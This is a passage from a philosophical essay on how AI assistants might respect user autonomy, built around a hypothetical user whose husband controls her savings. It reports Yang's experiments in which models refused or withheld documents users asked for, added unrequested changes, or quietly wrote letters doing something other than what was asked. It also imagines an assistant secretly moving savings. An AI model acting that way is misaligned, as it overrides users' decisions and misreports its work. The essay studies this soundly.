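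Anderson's approach also has difficulties. In a society that required a husband's signature before his wife could open a bank account, Ana would count as unfit to manage money under the accepted criteria. People who criticise that regime need standards that don't come from it, and they may disagree about those too. Benson could also reply that the physician's wife in his example lost something real, whatever criteria her society used. A company is also less answerable than a government, because citizens can vote a government out, while Ana's sister can only complain to the company.

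### Taking a side and being unfair

Even if every starting conception takes some side, some may still be fair. The authority that opened its field to all sports rejected the idea that cricket deserves special help, but it didn't wrong the cricketers. Patten contrasts this with a special tax on lacrosse, which an authority imposes because lacrosse fans are keen enough to keep paying. Even if the money goes to something essential, such as schools, he thinks the tax is unfair because it makes one group carry a burden that everyone should share. It denies lacrosse fans a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good.

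Patten thinks a policy that is unfair in this way may still be justified overall, because other considerations can outweigh the reasons for neutrality. In his view, though, the state does people an injustice if it disfavours their conception of the good without properly weighing those reasons.

To show that a starting conception is unfair, and not just that it takes a side, a critic therefore has to identify users who bear a burden that others don't. She also has to show that nothing the company owes its users justifies this burden, perhaps because a lighter one would have served the same purpose. Her case is stronger if the burden affects something central to people's lives. Patten thinks the reasons for neutrality are especially strong in matters such as religion, sexuality and family, and Ana's position in her marriage surely belongs with these.

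A starting conception that required users to control their own money would probably be unfair by this test. It would deny every option on the menu to people who already depend on others, and Ana would learn from it that the company doesn't think her word counts. The simple check doesn't burden a follower of Benson in this way if she has her own salary and a firm sense of her worth. She can select the substantive conception as easily as any other. She may think the company is wrong about autonomy, but its mistake does her very little harm.

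It is harder to say whether the simple check is fair to Ana. She gets the conception she asked for, and Patten uses "self-determination" to mean being able to pursue the conception of the good one actually has. But when he says that people can't complain if their choices turn out badly, he assumes that they have a fair share of resources, and Ana doesn't, because her husband controls the money. Patten mentions the objection that doing nothing while a bully beats up someone weaker is an odd way of not taking sides. He doesn't think this shows that the authority must help the cricketers, who merely have an unpopular taste. The objection is stronger against an assistant that moves the savings out of Ana's reach and doesn't tell her because she passed the check.

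## How assistants influence the choice, and what they could offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their assistants to respect users' autonomy. Neither company appears to let users choose what that means, although users can change many other things about how an assistant treats them.

### What the developers mean by autonomy

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It published a new version on 29 October 2026 and admitted that its current models don't fully follow it yet, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the Model Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, care, and respect for people's autonomy, which OpenAI calls "human agency".

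An assistant can be faithful to a user's intent without obeying literally. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that OpenAI thinks models that follow instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, but models that secretly decide what people really want are paternalistic. If a user is about to send an angry email, ChatGPT can help him consider whether he will regret it, but it must not treat its prediction as his decision. The commentator thezvi adds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

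This behavior is closest to a procedural conception of autonomy. The model considers what the user would think on reflection, and if he confirms the request, he normally gets what he asked for. He doesn't have to respect himself or have any power over his circumstances.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). In it, respecting autonomy includes respecting the user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, disagrees with, Claude can say so but should try to fix it the way the programmer wants. This right is autonomy in Feinberg's fourth sense, the authority to govern oneself. Claude doesn't have to find out whether the programmer's preference is really his own.

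Anthropic addresses much of what worries Benson and Oshana separately, as a matter of wellbeing. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Claude could therefore have a reason to mention Ana's savings without judging that she lacks autonomy. It would still have to weigh that reason against her right to decide, and Anthropic admits that it has difficulty saying how much latitude users should get. Anthropic's test for acceptable reliance on Claude is again whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection, and Ana might endorse hers.

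### What users can change

The previous year's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranked instructions by authority. Nobody outside the company can override the top-level rules, but users can override many defaults, some explicitly and others just by the way they talk. thezvi considers this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Anthropic similarly lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it further within the limits those businesses set.

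Most of these settings concern style or the kind of help a user gets. Users can ask a model to argue from a particular political perspective, for example, but Infobae reports that OpenAI doesn't want the model to infer such a preference by predicting what they would like to hear. None of these settings determines which of a user's later instructions count as self-governed.

Clubic describes an example from the new Model Spec that is the nearest thing to a user choosing a conception of autonomy. A user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask.

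Ana could similarly ask the assistant to check, whenever she gives up money, whether she is undervaluing herself. That would resemble picking the substantive conception. But OpenAI, not the user, limits the earlier instruction to prompting one question. In the 2025 version, a later message from the same user generally overrode an earlier one it contradicted.

A case in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows why someone might want a stronger setting. A programmer told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn how the parts fitted together. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. If the assistant had asked once and then complied, he would have learned less. But an assistant that always held to the earlier instruction could trap someone who had changed his mind for good reasons. To choose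 between these rules, the developer has to decide, before the user says anything, which of his instructions represents what he really wants.

### How an assistant can shape a pick

Designers influence people's choices even when they don't argue for anything. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% stayed donors when they were enrolled unless they opted out, and 79% agreed when there was no default. If the company preselected the procedural conception, some users would probably keep it just because it was already selected. Removing the preselection would help, but the assistant would still need some way to treat Ana until she picked.

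An assistant that explains the menu can also influence Ana by how it words the descriptions. Yang cites earlier research in which writing assistants with built-in opinions shifted the views people expressed in their texts and their attitudes afterwards. Models also tend to agree with users, and stored user profiles can strengthen this tendency. An assistant that remembered Ana's low opinion of herself might describe the procedural conception in a way that suited that opinion.

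Yang is concerned with the opposite problem, that an assistant keeps its old picture of a user after the user has changed direction. In one experiment, six models each talked with a simulated executive about his decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations the executive stood by the decision or wavered but kept returning to it, and in others he came to regret it. After ten rounds he reversed his position without explanation, asking for an email inviting Alex back or, if he had come to regret the removal, for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

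In 45 conversations per model, GPT-5.5 produced the requested document every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro 44 times each, GLM-5 34 times, Kimi K2.6 26 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4 times. Claude usually withheld the document until the executive explained or reconsidered. Kimi refused outright in 17 of the 19 conversations where it didn't produce the document. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they complied in all 130 cases, so their resistance came from the conversation, not from a fixed view about Alex.

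Even when the models complied with the executive's request, 71 of the 197 documents they produced contained changes he hadn't requested, such as an added apology. In a second experiment, a founder decided during the conversation to keep her company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote an email announcing that decision in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld the email in 45 and wrote one that merely postponed the plan to go public in the other 36.

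This matters if Ana changes her mind. Suppose she has deferred to her husband through months of conversation and then picks the substantive conception. One assistant might keep asking whether she means it. Another might accept the new setting but soften its questions until they raise no doubts, and Ana could easily miss this. The experiment is weaker evidence of which assistants would behave in these ways now, since companies have replaced several of the models it tested. The simulated executive also gave no reasons, and a person who explained why she had changed her mind might meet less resistance.

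### Changing direction with an assistant's help

Yang then studied people. In July 2026, 360 American adults took part in an online scenario in which they invested an imaginary $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it. When the lead investor pulled out $6,000, they chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The replies came from a script, not from a live model, and participants got one of six at random:

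| The assistant's reply | Participants | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cancellation letter | 60 | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asks whether they want its view first | 61 | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Questions the decision | 60 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questions it by citing their own earlier reason | 62 | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Openly resists and cites their shared history | 57 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
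| Provides a letter that only suspends the investment | 60 | 86.7% | 11.7% |

The last row is the most worrying. Three-quarters of the people in that group sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked for, yet they rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 11 still said they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so nobody knows whether they changed their minds before sending it or accepted the result afterwards.

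Merely asking permission to give advice also reduced the number of people who went through with their decision. Inconvenience may explain some of this, because the assistant that obeyed supplied a draft immediately and the one that asked did not. It is unclear whether the reduction was bad for the participants, since some may have been right to hesitate. Even in the group whose assistant obeyed, 43.3% ended up preferring suspension to cancellation.

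Yang excluded another 125 people because unusually quick responses surged during a problem with the recruitment platform, but including them gave much the same results. A bigger limitation is that nobody's own money was at stake. Neither Yang nor Johnson and Goldstein asked anyone to choose a conception of autonomy, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Their results make it likely that an assistant could influence such a choice, but they don't show how strongly.

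The company therefore can't treat Ana's choice as evidence about Ana alone. Her choice may partly depend on which option came first, how the assistant described the others, and what it remembered about her. This strengthens the objection at premise 5, because the party that asks Ana to choose also helps determine her answer. Each of the five designs below would still let an assistant offer her something.

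### Declaring a standard and defending it

In the simplest design, the company chooses a starting conception, publishes it and gives its reasons. This concedes premise 5, since an outsider selects the conception, and abandons premise 1, since the company no longer claims that the assistant applies a conception because Ana chose it. When her sister complains, the company has to defend its standard publicly instead of pointing to a setting.

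A company that wanted a richer conception than the procedural one could start with Laitinen and Sahlgren's *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021). On their model, full autonomy requires the capacity to govern oneself, the exercise of that capacity, self-respect and respect from other people, as well as resources such as money and information. They include as many aspects as they can, so that someone who rejects one can still use the rest. Others have proposed a minimal conception in the hope that rival theories can all accept it.

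Ana would fall short on several of these aspects, but on this model the assistant still can't dismiss what she says. Laitinen and Sahlgren base the right to respect on a person's capacity to govern herself, not on whether she is currently doing so. They point out that if only people who led autonomous lives had this right, those whose upbringing had prevented them from becoming autonomous could not complain that anyone had violated it. An assistant using this standard would regard Ana's decision as hers to make and try not to reinforce her belief that her wishes hardly count. The standard doesn't specify what the assistant should do when Ana's instruction makes these two aims incompatible.

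They also argue that AI systems cannot literally respect anyone, because such systems aren't moral agents. There are still standards for what these systems should be like, and the people who design and use them have the corresponding duties. On this view, it would be natural for the company itself to answer to Ana's sister.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational assistants should have a fiduciary duty to their users, as physicians and lawyers do to the people they serve. The assistant would have to act in the user's best interests, protect her information and disclose conflicts of interest. Erickson thinks this duty follows partly from how companies design assistants, because by making them seem attentive and competent, companies encourage people to treat them as advisers.

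Such an adviser could hardly move Ana's savings out of her reach without telling her. It would probably also tell her that running the finances as her husband wishes may conflict with acting for her. But Erickson also wants users to keep their freedom, so someone who asks about vaping could get the information along with a warning. He suggests assistants consider how severe and likely a harm is, how quickly it would occur, and whether it would affect other people, but leaves open how to draw the line. He also accepts that people's best interests may depend partly on their culture.

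The disadvantage of this design for Ana is that she wouldn't have chosen the standard the assistant used, though she would know what it was and perhaps what the company thought was wrong with the alternatives. If she found the assistant's warnings insulting, the company could only explain why it disagreed.

### Acting where the conceptions agree

A more cautious company could let the assistant act freely only when all three conceptions on the menu recommend the same thing. This policy relies on the objection to premise 3 that succeeded for Chen's pick but not for Ana's.

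However, the conceptions agree about more in Ana's case than her table shows, because the table covers only her pick. When she first asks the assistant never to suggest alternatives, it could tell her that it would then stay silent even if she ended up with no savings in her own name. Even a procedural conception allows this explanation, since it requires her to understand what she is asking for. Benson's followers would welcome it because it treats her interests as worth mentioning. Oshana's followers would welcome it because a person can't use her power over money she doesn't know about.

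The assistant could also point out later changes that Ana couldn't have considered when she gave the instruction. Suppose her husband starts moving money into an account abroad a year later. It is doubtful that she meant her instruction to cover that, so an assistant using the procedural conception could ask her whether it does. This would largely answer her sister, who mainly wants Ana to know her situation.

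The three conceptions no longer agree if Ana listens to the explanation, understands it and repeats her order. Under the procedural conception, the assistant should then stay silent, while under the other two it has reasons to speak. The assistant could decline to manage the savings, but it would then be refusing an instruction that the procedural conception supports. The company therefore needs a further rule for the same cases that started the dispute.

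### Asking again under different conditions

The assistant could instead treat Ana's pick as provisional, following it for now and asking again under conditions that might change her answer, such as after a month, with the options in a different order, or when her husband is unlikely to be reading over her shoulder. This denies premise 1, because the pick is then evidence about what Ana wants rather than the final justification for everything else.

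Asking again in the same way would repeat any fault in the method. Changing the conditions is more useful because it removes some possible faults. If Ana picks the procedural conception only when it is first on the list, the company learns little about her from that pick. If she picks it regardless of the order, the timing and who is with her, the company can at least rule out those explanations. In Yang's experiment, many people changed their minds soon after signing a statement of their decision, even though their assistant hadn't challenged them, so there is good reason not to treat one answer as settled.

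But a company can misuse repetition. If the assistant asks again only after answers it considers unwise, it will tend to wear users down until they give the approved one. The rule thezvi describes has this weakness, because the assistant has to predict which requests people would not endorse on reflection. To predict that for Ana, it needs some idea of what her reflection should be like. It would be fairer to ask every user the same repeat questions on a fixed schedule, whatever they picked.

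Asking also has drawbacks. The people whose assistant asked permission to give its view were much less likely to carry out their decision, and Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for choices with high enough stakes. Choosing a standard for how the assistant treats all of Ana's later instructions probably qualifies. But a reminder on a shared tablet could cause trouble with her husband, and the assistant may not know enough about her home to choose a safe moment.

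If Ana's answers differ, the company has to decide which one to follow. Yang would have the assistant follow a user's current instruction if it is permissible, and use her history only to check or to start a discussion. That rule protects people who have changed their minds, but it also lets Ana's husband undo her choice by standing next to her when she answers. Even if her answers never differ, her upbringing may explain all of them, and reordering the menu would not reveal that.

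### Weighing the conceptions

The company could also admit that it doesn't know which conception is correct and let each one count in proportion to how likely it seems. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend an approach like this to conflicting moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Where the theories' judgments are comparable, they recommend the option with the highest expected value:

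expected value of an option = sum over the theories of (probability of the theory × value of the option according to that theory)

The conceptions on Ana's menu are theories of self-government and don't assign values to the assistant's actions. The designer has to add these, for example by judging how badly the assistant would wrong Ana by staying silent if the relational conception were true. Suppose she gives the procedural conception a probability of 0.5, the substantive one 0.3 and the relational one 0.2, and chooses these values:

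| Option | Procedural (0.5) | Substantive (0.3) | Relational (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent about the savings | 0 | −6 | −8 | −3.4 |
| Mention them once | −3 | 0 | −2 | −1.9 |
| Keep raising them | −10 | −4 | 0 | −6.2 |

Mentioning the savings once is the best option overall, even though silence would be better under the conception the designer considers most likely. This seems sensible because the assistant does a fairly small wrong if the procedural conception is true and avoids a large one if it is false.

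The design targets premise 3, since the assistant no longer needs a single conception to reach a verdict. It can also give weight to Ana's pick by treating it as more authoritative under some conceptions than under others.

This result depends mostly on the numbers, though. A second designer might think that ignoring an express instruction is three times as bad as the table implies. If she triples the procedural column, mentioning the savings once scores −4.9, and silence, still at −3.4, is the best option. She agrees with the first designer about how likely each conception is and how it ranks the options. They disagree only about how to compare a wrong under one conception with a wrong under another, and the conceptions themselves don't settle that.

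MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose other methods for theories whose values aren't comparable. For theories that only rank the options, they suggest a version of the Borda count in which more probable theories have more votes. If an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, weighted by the probability of each conception, silence gets 1.0, mentioning the savings once gets 1.3 and raising them repeatedly gets 0.7. Both designers would then mention the savings once, but they would no longer be considering how serious each wrong is.

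They could also be uncertain whether to use expected values or rankings. They would then need a method for weighing the methods, and might be uncertain about that as well. Philip Trammell discusses this second regress in *Fixed-Point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty*. He shows that, under certain conditions, the values at higher and higher levels converge, so someone who is uncertain at every level can still reach a definite answer.

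For example, suppose that two conceptions are equally likely, and that mentioning the savings is worth 8 on one and 0 on the other. The designer can't decide whether to average the values or, out of caution, use the lower one. Averaging gives 4 and caution gives 0. Still undecided, she applies both methods to those results and gets 2 and 0, then 1 and 0, and so on. The average halves each time, so it approaches the cautious answer of 0.

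If the designer had instead been torn between the average and the highest value, she would have got 4 and 8, then 6 and 8, then 7 and 8, approaching 8. The regress ends in both cases, but where it ends depends on which methods she was willing to consider. Trammell's result could therefore reassure a designer that her uncertainty won't paralyse her. It doesn't make the answer Ana's, because the designer supplies the probabilities, the values and the list of methods. Asking Ana for her probabilities would restore her role, but Ana's sister would have the same doubts about them as about Ana's pick.

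### Letting users choose how the assistant asks

The last design comes from medical research, where scientists often want to reuse health records or tissue samples for studies nobody had planned at the time of collection. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm propose meta-consent, in which people decide in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. They can require a separate request for each study, give permission for a range of studies, or agree to or refuse everything, and they can choose differently for different kinds of data and research.

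An assistant could offer Ana a similar choice without mentioning theories of autonomy. She might decide whether it should tell her immediately when an arrangement leaves her with no money of her own, mention it in a yearly summary, tell her only if she asks, or never tell her. These options are easier to understand than three philosophical conceptions, and she can picture living with each one at home. She might well prefer the yearly summary to constant questions or complete silence. Her choice would also be better evidence of what she wants, because people can know how often they want to hear about money without having a view on what makes a choice autonomous.

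This design denies premise 1 because the assistant applies a practice Ana chose without claiming that she selected the right conception. But premise 2 still applies to the practice. If she picks "never" because she thinks her wishes hardly count, her sister will ask why that choice should bind the assistant any more than the old one did.

Meta-consent has also been criticised in medicine, where Neil Manson argues that Ploug and Holm haven't shown that researchers owe people this kind of choice. Ploug and Holm have replied in defence of meta-consent. A company could offer Ana the choice without settling that dispute, because a choice can be worth offering even if nobody has a right to it. But if she has no right to it, her choice does less to justify the assistant's later silence.

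The comparison with medicine is also an imperfect fit for Ana's case. Ethics committees and the law decide which studies can go ahead, so a donor who chooses badly still has some protection. A study that uses an old tissue sample rarely changes the donor's life, whereas Ana's setting could affect whether she can afford to leave her husband.

The company could provide some of the missing protection by limiting what Ana can switch off. OpenAI did something similar in its 2025 Model Spec, where it committed to giving users of its own consumer products easy access to reliable safety-critical information. thezvi finds those commitments unchanged in the latest version. A company could argue that having no money to leave with is a safety matter, at least if there are signs that Ana is afraid of her husband. Without such signs, it could still remove the "never" setting, leaving "only if I ask" as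 the quietest. Ana's late-night question about what she would live on would then count as asking, and the assistant could tell her that none of the savings are in her name.
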